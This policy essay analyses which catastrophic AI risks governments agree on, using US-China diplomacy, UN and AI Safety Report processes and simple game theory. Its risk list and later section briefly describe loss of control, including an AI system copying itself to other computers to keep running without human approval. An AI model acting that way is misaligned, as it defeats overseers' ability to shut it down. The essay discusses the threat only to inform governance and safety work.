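# Which catastrophic AI risks states agree on and which they dispute

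## The risks, the governments and what counts as agreement

Governments agree on some of the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and dispute others. Governments that are rivals in trade and defence have jointly stated that people must keep control of AI and that it must not help anyone build biological weapons. They have no comparable agreement on how far a state may use AI to monitor its own people, what it may remove from the internet, or how much it may leave to machines in war.

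The United States and China matter most here because they own most of the hardware. The United States has around three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers, and China around 15 percent, according to UN News' *AI explained*, which summarises a report by a United Nations scientific panel. In 2026 the presidents of both countries endorsed human control of AI. Xi Jinping spoke in general terms in Washington in September of keeping AI development "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Donald Trump's endorsement was narrower and comes second-hand from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,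 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The two governments stayed far apart on rules. China censors political speech online and defends this as a sovereign right, while US constitutional law forbids most such controls. No agreement between them limits how either country's security services use AI to watch people. Each wants AI for its armed forces, partly because the other does.

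### Seven risks

Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI, models that can do many kinds of task, from writing software to explaining a chemistry paper. People in the field call the most capable ones frontier models. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI, while most other writers use the term for AI smarter than humans. General-purpose models are dual-use, meaning that they serve protective or civilian ends as well as harmful or military ones, so a government that wants to restrict a dangerous ability usually also has a use for it.

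Seven risks come up repeatedly when governments and researchers discuss AI and catastrophe:

- Loss of control means AI systems acting outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. One form is autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human approval, so that switching off the original no longer stops it.
- Biological weapons assistance means AI helping someone to make or spread a dangerous pathogen. What matters is uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from AI compared with other sources such as the internet. With enough of it, a small group that would otherwise have failed in the laboratory could start an epidemic.
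- Cyber offence is the use of AI to break into computer systems, to steal from them or to disable them. An attack that cut the power to a large region in winter would kill people who depend on heating and hospitals.
- Military AI includes drones that pick their own targets and software that advises commanders. An early-warning system might mistake an exercise for an attack, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might believe it.
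- Disinformation is false material that someone spreads in order to deceive. A forged recording of a president announcing a missile strike could cause panic at home, or a real strike from the country next door.
- Surveillance becomes a risk of this size when AI lets a government watch far more people than human agents ever could. By linking cameras, phone records and private messages, the police could identify everyone at a protest and arrest the organisers of the next one before it begins.
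- Power concentration means AI giving a person, a firm or a government control that the usual checks can no longer limit. A president who wants to ignore a lost election has always needed soldiers and officials who will obey; if machines did enough of their work, their refusal might not matter.

The risks on this list overlap. Surveillance can be a means of concentrating power, and an AI system that escapes control may well do so through a cyberattack. With surveillance and power concentration, a government negotiating an agreement may also be the source of the danger, in which case it would be bargaining over limits on its own conduct.

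### What makes a risk catastrophic

The UN panel's experts also worry about sexually explicit deepfakes, fraud, and chatbots that reinforce harmful beliefs, according to UN News. These are serious harms, but few people would call them catastrophic. A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, and there is no settled view of which harms count.

In a narrow sense, a catastrophe means mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over society. AI looks most like a shared threat in this sense. Analysts told ABC News that an extinction event would devastate China and the United States along with everyone else, and that terrorist attacks using AI could endanger both countries, but the analysts disagreed about how likely a disaster from out-of-control AI is. The broad sense also includes lasting repression or the collapse of a political order. A state that used AI to make organised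 opposition impossible for generations would have caused a catastrophe in this sense, even if nobody had died in any single event.

Loss of control and biological weapons easily fit the narrow sense of "catastrophic". Cyber offence and military AI fit it only in the most severe cases, such as a nuclear exchange, and not in cases like the theft of a bank's records. Disinformation and surveillance usually fit only the broad sense, unless they lead to a war or a massacre.

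Whether concentration of power counts as a loss of "human control" depends on whether the phrase means control by some human or by people in general. If one ruler governed a country through AI systems that nobody else could resist, a human would still be in control, but people in general would not. This ambiguity may be part of the reason very different governments can all endorse the phrase.

The choice between the two senses is also political. A government that relies on surveillance has a reason to prefer the narrow sense. The broad sense can appeal to a government that treats criticism from abroad as a threat to political order, because it lets that government present censorship as protection against catastrophe. Opposing sides may also disagree about whether an upheaval is a collapse of order or a revolution.

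### Three levels of agreement

States can agree about a risk at three levels. Recognition means naming the risk together, commitment means promising to act on it, and verification means letting others check that the promise was kept.

For biological weapons assistance, recognition would be a joint statement that AI could help someone start an epidemic. A commitment might oblige each government to make its companies test frontier models for that ability before releasing them. Verification would give foreign experts a right to see the tests. Each step is much harder for states to accept than the one before, because a statement requires almost nothing of them, a test can delay a product, and an inspector may learn how a rival's best model works. States have stopped short of verification before. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1975, renounced such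 weapons but have never agreed on a system of inspections.

A state may also sign a statement about a risk and then oppose every rule that would reduce it. Trump came close to this position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He told the other leaders that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements, and that "we have to be very careful in managing those bad elements". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that in the same remarks he said the United States opposed regulation that would "control and stifle" the technology and would not allow it. A government can consistently think a danger is real and still expect rules to do more harm than good, or expect its rivals to break them. Counting the governments that acknowledge AI's dangers therefore shows very little, because it groups the United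 States with those that want binding limits.

Competition explains much of the gap between recognition and the other two levels. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Some commitments exist but lack detail. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notification, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may have. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on one, a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear at the time which incidents would be serious enough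 for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Until the two governments settle those questions, neither could easily show that the other had failed to use the channel. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions has the same weakness. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how it will work.

The three levels measure what states accept from one another, not how safe they are. A government that strictly tests its own companies' models but signs no international agreements may do more to prevent an epidemic than one that signs them all.

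### Where governments discuss these risks

There are four main forums:

- The AI summits, a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, bring governments and AI companies together and usually end with a non-binding declaration.
- The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in 2025, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which member states discuss international approaches and which opened in Geneva in July 2026.
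- The arms-control talks in Geneva deal with autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and governments there have split between binding rules and a less formal process, as described in EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).
- The United States and China also talk directly, through meetings of their presidents and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

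### What the evidence can and cannot show

Declarations are the most visible evidence of agreement and probably the easiest to overrate. Governments can endorse the same words without meaning the same thing by them. In May 2026 the United States and China both endorsed "strategic stability" at a summit in Beijing. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

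An account from only one government is even weaker evidence of agreement. After the same summit, a US fact sheet listed an agreement that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). This is a reason for some caution about Bessent's description of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. The evidence for the incident channel is stronger because both governments announced it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

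Reports differ on the wording of Trump's speech at APEC. IANS, relying on White House press pool reports, says he opposed "robust" regulation of AI. Anadolu Agency's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says "globalist" instead. "Robust" would cover strict rules of any origin, including American ones, while "globalist" is aimed at international rules. The difference matters little because in both versions he also rejects anything that would control or stifle the technology, but it would be unwise to base an argument on either adjective.

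Public statements can understate agreement too. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials were discussing AI guardrails in September 2026 while Trump publicly rejected them.

On 25 November 2026 a UN committee voted on a draft resolution on AI governance to which the United States and the European Union had objected. Seventy-nine states voted in favour, 57 voted against and 47 abstained, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft passed with the support of only 43 percent of the 183 states that took part, which counts against claims of a world consensus. The tally does not show why states voted as they did. The dispute concerned the UN's role in discussions of AI outside the military field, so a state could vote no and still think AI extremely dangerous.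 The European Union, for example, objected to the draft but has an extensive AI law of its own.

National policy documents, such as laws, strategies and export controls, show more clearly what a government will make sacrifices for. AsiaOne reported that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent maintained that competition would not affect the military understanding. He may be right, but the chip rules are better evidence of how far Washington trusts Beijing with the technology than the understanding is. Policy documents are still limited evidence, because a strategy may never be carried out and governments do not publish their secret programmes. Counting them does not help much either, since the UN panel found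 that more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines exist worldwide and that hardly anyone tests whether they work.

Expert reports assess the evidence about a risk, not governments' positions on it. The UN panel's 40 members come from every region, but they serve in a personal capacity and their role is scientific rather than regulatory, so their agreement doesn't commit any government. They also face what UN News calls an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers want reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have moved on by the time the data exist. Unofficial meetings between experts from rival countries, known as track II dialogues, give a further hint of where common ground might lie. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in one on AI and national security for seven years, discusses shared American and Chinese concerns about AI-enabled cyber and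 biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Such talks are easier to hold because the experts don't have to speak for their governments, but this also makes the results harder to interpret.

Opinion polls measure public fears, which a government may ignore. Their results are difficult to compare across countries because a question's meaning can shift in translation, and people who live under heavy surveillance may hesitate to tell a stranger that it worries them. Pollsters also choose which dangers to list, so respondents cannot rank power concentration first if the questionnaire leaves it out.

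## Why a safeguard can protect every state or threaten one

A ban on AI that helps terrorists make a virus would protect every government, including those that distrust each other. A ban on AI that identifies protesters would protect them, but a government that fears protest would lose a tool it relies on. Such differences in what a safeguard gives each state and what it takes away explain much of why states agree on some risks and dispute others.

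### Four questions to ask of any risk

- Does the harm reach every government? If a disaster would cross borders, each government has its own reason to prevent it, whatever it thinks of the others. If the harm falls on one country's dissidents, governments elsewhere may object, but they aren't in danger.
- Does any government want the dangerous capability for itself? States give up weapons they have little use for more easily than weapons they are counting on.
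- Does the safeguard require judging how a state rules its own people? A limit on what a model explains about pathogens does not. A limit on what the police may do with AI does, and a government that signed it might be accepting a verdict on itself.
- Can others check compliance without learning secrets? Counting missile silos from a satellite reveals little about how the missiles work. Examining an AI model may reveal a great deal.

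Agreement should be easiest when the harm reaches everyone, no state wants the capability, no state has to judge another's regime, and the checks reveal nothing sensitive. Few AI risks, if any, meet all four conditions.

### Three small games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, helps show how the answers affect a negotiation. In a simple example, two states each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for a state, and they are illustrative rather than measured.

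| What the two states do | Game (a) | Game (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In game (a), a state that trusts its rival does best by restraining itself, since 3 is more than 2. A state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, since 1 is more than 0. If a state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability p, restraint yields 3p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so restraint is better when p is above one half. Both states want the same outcome but can fail to reach it because each doubts the other. Political scientists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit.

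Game (b) is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Trust alone doesn't help, since a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing.

Repetition can sustain restraint in game (b). Suppose the states play it every year, each races permanently once it detects the other racing, and each values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year, or 4 + d/(1 − d) in all. Restraint is worth more if d is above one third. But if the rival takes two years to notice the cheating, d has to be above about 0.58, so slow detection can break an agreement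 that would otherwise hold. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar effect in a fuller model of two AI firms, where restraint is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its internal progress. Repetition also doesn't help a state that expects the first big lead to be permanent, because it could not punish cheating later.

In game (c), a rule gives one state a payoff of 3 and the other −1, while without it both get 0. The second state refuses the rule, and neither trust nor inspections will change its mind. It will agree only if the first state offers something in return, perhaps on another issue. An offer worth between 1 and 3 would leave both better off. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), expected such compensation to be common where countries differ greatly.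 Still, a ruler who expects to lose power because of the rule may refuse any offer.

Writers on AI disagree about whether the race is more like a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, mainly because they disagree about how much a lead is worth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, and the rival's capability counts for more when hostility is greater, so pausing alone always makes a state less secure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the race as a stag hunt. It gives each state a payoff of 5 if neither races and 3 if it races alone, because cooperation reduces shared dangers, including military escalation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability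 races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This seems sensible, since two states can compete over speed while each wants the other to be careful.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether two firms race or hold back depends on the size of the danger. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, the firms always race. At middling levels they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, and at high levels racing at full speed is no longer stable. Faster safety research makes restraint easier but doesn't rule out a race. The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

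There may not even be a dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players each earn 2 per round if both cut corners and 1 if both are careful. Without any risk of disaster, both do better by being careless. They do better by being careful only when a careless player's chance of losing everything can reach about 13 percent. A government that privately puts the danger below a threshold like this could sincerely call AI risky and still see nothing to negotiate.

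A very large danger doesn't guarantee restraint either. If the payoff for mutual racing in game (b) were −1 instead of 1, a state that expected its rival to race would hold back to avoid disaster. In this game, called Chicken, each state would gain by convincing the other that it will race whatever the danger.

These games all leave out a lot. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argued that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Real governments can choose among many degrees of restraint, and their ministries and companies often want different things. The games are more useful for working out what an agreement would need than for predicting whether states will reach one.

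### How protection becomes a threat

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, which can happen even if neither wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with ordinary life, where someone can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain needed a large navy before the First World War to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid German trade and cut off German colonies.

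Jervis argued that the security dilemma weakens when defence is easier than attack, and almost disappears when a state can defend itself in ways that are plainly useless for attack. The second condition is hard to meet with AI because the technology has both civilian and military uses. From outside, a data centre that trains a model for drug discovery looks much like one that trains a model for weapons design.

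The dilemma also depends on how much a state loses when a rival takes advantage of it. In game (a), if the payoff for being the only restrained state were 0.5 instead of 0, the trust a state needs would fall from one half to one third. A state can wait and see if it could survive being cheated for a year, but not if it expects a rival's lead to destroy it.

Governments sometimes do not consider the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and concluded that Britain should build, without considering the case in which neither did.

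### When the least careful state sets everyone's safety

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the example of an island where people build dykes to prevent flooding. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* explains that the lowest dyke determines how safe everyone is, so raising the others achieves nothing. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Climate change is different, because cuts by the large emitters help even if small countries do nothing. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody.

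Cooperation on weakest-link problems can be hard, even though a state that neglects its own part loses the benefit too. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, estimated that the worldwide benefits of eradicating smallpox were more than 400 times the cost, yet found that the effort very nearly failed. Some countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease at home, and raising money from the others was difficult. If a dangerous AI system could escape from any laboratory in the world, richer states might likewise have to pay for precautions in poorer ones.

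Only a few countries can build frontier AI models, but many more can use the models those countries release. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, contrasts nuclear arsenals, which a handful of states keep in known places, with AI models, which developers everywhere can use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, Chinese models' share of traffic rose from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September.

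This makes agreements harder to enforce. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett explains that two countries can often enforce a deal by themselves. If Canada stopped cleaning up the Great Lakes, the United States could credibly threaten to stop too. The threat is less credible when a deal has many members, because abandoning it to punish one country hurts all the others. A deal between the United States and China would be easier to enforce than a worldwide one, but a weakest-link danger may require every country to take part.

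### When a safeguard judges a government

Barrett later argued that protecting human rights is also a global public good, because people everywhere suffer when they learn of abuses. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, objected that on this reasoning covering up a massacre might do as well as preventing one, and more cheaply. People also disagree about which practices are abuses, and some will fight a ban because they think the ban itself is wrong. Anomaly thought rights violations should be opposed on other grounds. The objection is convincing, and it explains why a rule on surveillance looks more like game (c) than game (a), because some governments would count the rule as a loss however good it was.

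The claim that one state's internal affairs endanger another is also old, and not only liberals have made it. Metternich, the Austrian statesman of the early nineteenth century, used it to justify supervising the politics of the Italian states. Jervis notes that foreign revolutions, including democratic ones, could encourage groups inside Austria to rise up. A government today could use the same argument against a neighbour's surveillance or free press.

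### What rivals can check and share

Rivals have sometimes cooperated on dangerous technology without revealing much to each other. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, using sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses both cases to explore what similar work on AI might be possible. The United States and Russia have both left Open Skies, so even a well-designed check may not last if relations between the states worsen.

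They assessed each area of research by asking whether working on it together would make AI in general more powerful, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. They compared four areas:

- Verification research looks for ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. They judged it suitable, because confirming what a state has already declared need not improve anyone's AI. There are still dangers. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a partner might plant a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance. Developing the tools in public would make such a flaw easier to find.
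- Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They judged these suitable too, because protocols mostly set down what all sides already know and require no access to anyone's systems. A state may still push for standards that favour its own companies.
- Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. This is harder, because the same computers can train dangerous models and a partner could insert a back door.
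- Evaluations are tests of what a model can do. These are harder as well, because testers use special techniques to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use those techniques to improve its own. A test of hacking ability may also draw on secret knowledge.

Parts of the two harder areas look fairly safe to share, and Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid either area. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so the easiest work to share may not prevent the most harm. If two states agreed on testing rules but kept their methods secret, neither would know how good the other's tests were.

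Their criteria also leave out how a state governs. They cite tests for false or biased content as an example of work that exposes few secrets. Such tests probably do expose few secrets, but Washington and Beijing would first have to agree on what is false.

A state can still leave an agreement that has compliance checks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much a state would improve its chance of winning the race by suddenly defecting. An agreement should be more stable the smaller that gain is and the more the agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe.

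### When states misread their own interests

States can share an interest without recognizing it. A government may underestimate a danger, or believe that it can control whatever it builds. Suppose the true payoffs are those of game (a), but one state is so confident of staying in control that it thinks its payoff from racing alone would be 4. That state races, and its rival, which understands the true payoffs, races too because 1 is better than 0, so one government's overconfidence is enough to spoil the outcome for both.

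In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue for a moratorium on AI much smarter than humans. In their model, two states will each pause out of self-interest if the harm from losing control is large enough compared with the benefit of winning safely. They add that governments act on how harmful they believe losing control would be, and argue that governments' estimates of this harm are rising. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what heads of government believe.

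States misread each other too. Jervis describes how a government that sees its own arms as plainly defensive will take a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Trusting a hostile state can be a worse mistake. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their conciliation helped bring on the war it was meant to prevent. So telling governments to trust each other more is not a general remedy.

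### The questions applied to loss of control

A severe loss of control over an AI system would harm every government, though a minor escape might hurt only the company responsible. Loss of control is also a weakest-link problem, because a system that escaped from the least careful laboratory could copy itself to computers in other countries.

No government has an obvious use for an AI that nobody controls, but several want the very capable systems that could become uncontrollable, and precautions can slow their development. The more a lead is worth, the further this moves the situation from game (a) towards game (b).

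Safeguards would rarely require anyone to judge how a state governs. A one-party state and a democracy could each test whether a model tries to copy itself and keep the means to shut it down.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could share techniques that reliably stop an AI system from replicating or improving itself without human approval, as long as the techniques reveal nothing sensitive. Confirming that a rival has kept to a limit on training is much harder, because methods for verifying the use of computing power were still at an early stage when Bucknall and colleagues wrote.

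Given these answers, we would expect governments to agree readily that people must stay in control, to share some safety techniques, and to resist any limit on how fast they can develop AI.

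## How international scientific reports choose which risks to cover

Two international reports summarise the science of AI risk for governments. One is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, and the other comes from the UN's scientific panel. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that a shared, science-based understanding is an important first step towards acting together. The chair makes most of the decisions about what the first report covers. Governments settled part of the second report's scope before the experts began writing.

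### Who has the final say over the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find the report a permanent home (UK government, 2025).

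The rules for the first report, which appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. Governments nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if they fail, the chair decides. An adviser who still objects cannot block the wording but can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

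At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government can therefore hold up wording it dislikes, but it then finds the approved text harder to disown. No government has such a veto over the AI Safety Report, which makes the report quicker to write, probably blunter, and easier to ignore.

The first edition involved 96 experts. The second involved more than 100, and over 30 of them wrote it. Drafts of the second went first to outside specialists, then to the government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the company reviewers, so the firms that build the most capable models commented on an assessment of their own products.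 The writers adopted comments only where they thought it appropriate.

A government endorses very little by nominating an adviser. The advisers to the second edition gave "technical feedback only", and both editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or the governments that supported the work. Some nominees are officials and others are academics. For the first edition, the United States nominated an official from its Commerce Department, and China nominated a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The advisers are supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the list of members for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, but this doesn't bind the state. Nomination therefore shows only that a government was willing to take part, which is less than recognition, the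 weakest level of agreement.

### What the second edition left out

The first edition has sections on 13 risks and the second has sections on eight. Seven of those eight carried over from the first, mostly under new titles, and one is new.

| January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Harm to individuals through fake content | Kept, as AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Kept, as influence and manipulation |
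| Cyber offence | Kept, as cyberattacks |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Kept, as biological and chemical risks |
| Reliability issues | Kept, as reliability challenges |
| Bias | No section |
| Loss of control | Kept |
| Labour market risks | Kept, as labour market impacts |
| Global divide in AI research and development | No section |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
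| Risks to the environment | No section |
| Risks to privacy | No section |
| Copyright infringement | No section |
| No section | Risks to human autonomy |

A discussion of open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, moved from the chapter on risks to the chapter on managing risks.

Bengio and colleagues say that, after extensive consultation, they narrowed the report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that careful analysis is most useful there because scientific understanding is most limited. They also wanted to complement assessments of AI's broader effects, including the UN panel's. They support the choice by citing the Bletchley declaration, in which governments emphasised misuse, control and cybersecurity at the frontier but also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

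This is a reasonable way to divide the work, and it explains the loss of the copyright section well enough, but it is less convincing for market concentration. According to the second edition, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the power of the few firms that can afford it looks very much like a frontier risk. The reliability section stayed in, although AI systems have been inventing facts for years. A footnote on the narrower scope gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of other topics in the first edition, but does not mention market concentration. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, wrote in a foreword that the second edition reviews the concentration of power, but it has no section on the subject.

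The chair had authority over the scope, so the omission of these topics doesn't show that governments removed them. Neither edition has a section on military AI or state surveillance. The first edition's privacy section came closest to covering surveillance, but the second edition dropped it, along with the section on market concentration. The second edition therefore has no section on three of the seven risks, and governments dispute all three. A reader who took its table of contents as a list of AI dangers would overestimate how many of them governments agree on.

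The handover to the UN was also premature. When Bengio and colleagues published the second edition in early February 2026, the UN panel had no members. The General Assembly appointed them later that month, and they published their first report in July.

Both editions record disagreement among the experts. In the first, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about what AI can do, what the risks are and how to reduce them. In the second, they say only that they "differ on some points", but they describe specific disputes and uncertainties. Economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those that AI eliminates. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in cyberspace, and hard to tell how far the difficulty of obtaining materials still stops people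 from making biological weapons. These are all disputes over evidence, whereas better data wouldn't settle what a government should be allowed to do to its own people.

### Which governments backed each edition

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first edition, as did the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The second edition lists the same countries and organisations except the United States. A UK government list from July 2025 still included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, so the United States left within the following seven months.

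Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts of the report but declined to sign the final version. It may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, since it had just left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. The refusal was mostly symbolic, because signing would not have committed the US government to anything in the report.

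American experts and companies were as involved as before. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the second edition, and most of the big American AI developers reviewed it. China's government kept its nominee, and two Tsinghua University professors served as senior advisers. The US withdrawal is much stronger evidence about how Washington views international bodies than about how dangerous it thinks AI is.

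### How governments limited the UN panel

Governments negotiated the UN panel's terms of reference, and the General Assembly adopted them without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325 (*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list of candidates, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The Assembly then appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they are to produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", along with shorter briefs if they see a need.

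The resolution also limits the panel to "the non-military domain", a limit that negotiators tightened over successive drafts. In an early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase described only the Global Digital Compact, the earlier agreement in which governments had promised to create the panel. A United Nations draft of 24 June applied it to the resolution itself, which now "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July the negotiators had extended it to all of the panel's work, in a United Nations draft whose wording the Assembly then adopted. This final wording bars the panel from including a chapter on autonomous weapons, which the June wording might have allowed.

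States had a good reason to exclude the military domain from the UN scientific panel's mandate, since arms-control talks in Geneva already deal with autonomous weapons. But those talks have no standing scientific panel, and the exclusion covers more than autonomous weapons. The resolution does not mention chemical or biological weapons, but the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies also falls outside the mandate wherever it concerns the military domain. The panel can therefore study whether AI would help a terrorist group start an epidemic, which the report lists among the questions on which the evidence is still poor. It cannot study whether AI would help an army do the same, even though an engineered virus would spread in the same way whoever released it.

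### The vote on the panel's members

The Assembly appointed the 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. About 61 percent of the UN's 193 member states voted in favour, and 72 did not vote.

The General Assembly held a recorded vote only because the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the US representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" on grounds of sovereignty and called it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will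 decide economic and strategic competition. The US diplomat Lauren Lovelace also said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy, so the United States was presumably worried about how others would use the panel's findings. When the first report appeared, Secretary-General António Guterres did urge leaders to "use this shared evidence to act together, and without delay" (United Nations, 2026). A government that wants no international rules on AI has some reason to distrust a body whose findings others will cite in favour of such rules. But this is an objection to the UN's role, and the United States voted against the panel before it had published anything, so the vote is no evidence of which AI risks the US government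 takes seriously.

Ukraine abstained because it objected to the panel's Russian member, not because of AI risk. Its representative supported the panel but said the member had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. China voted yes and asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, meaning help for countries that lack AI expertise.

The United States has two members despite its opposition. China also has two, the most the resolution allows any country, and there are members from Russia, Iran, Egypt and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

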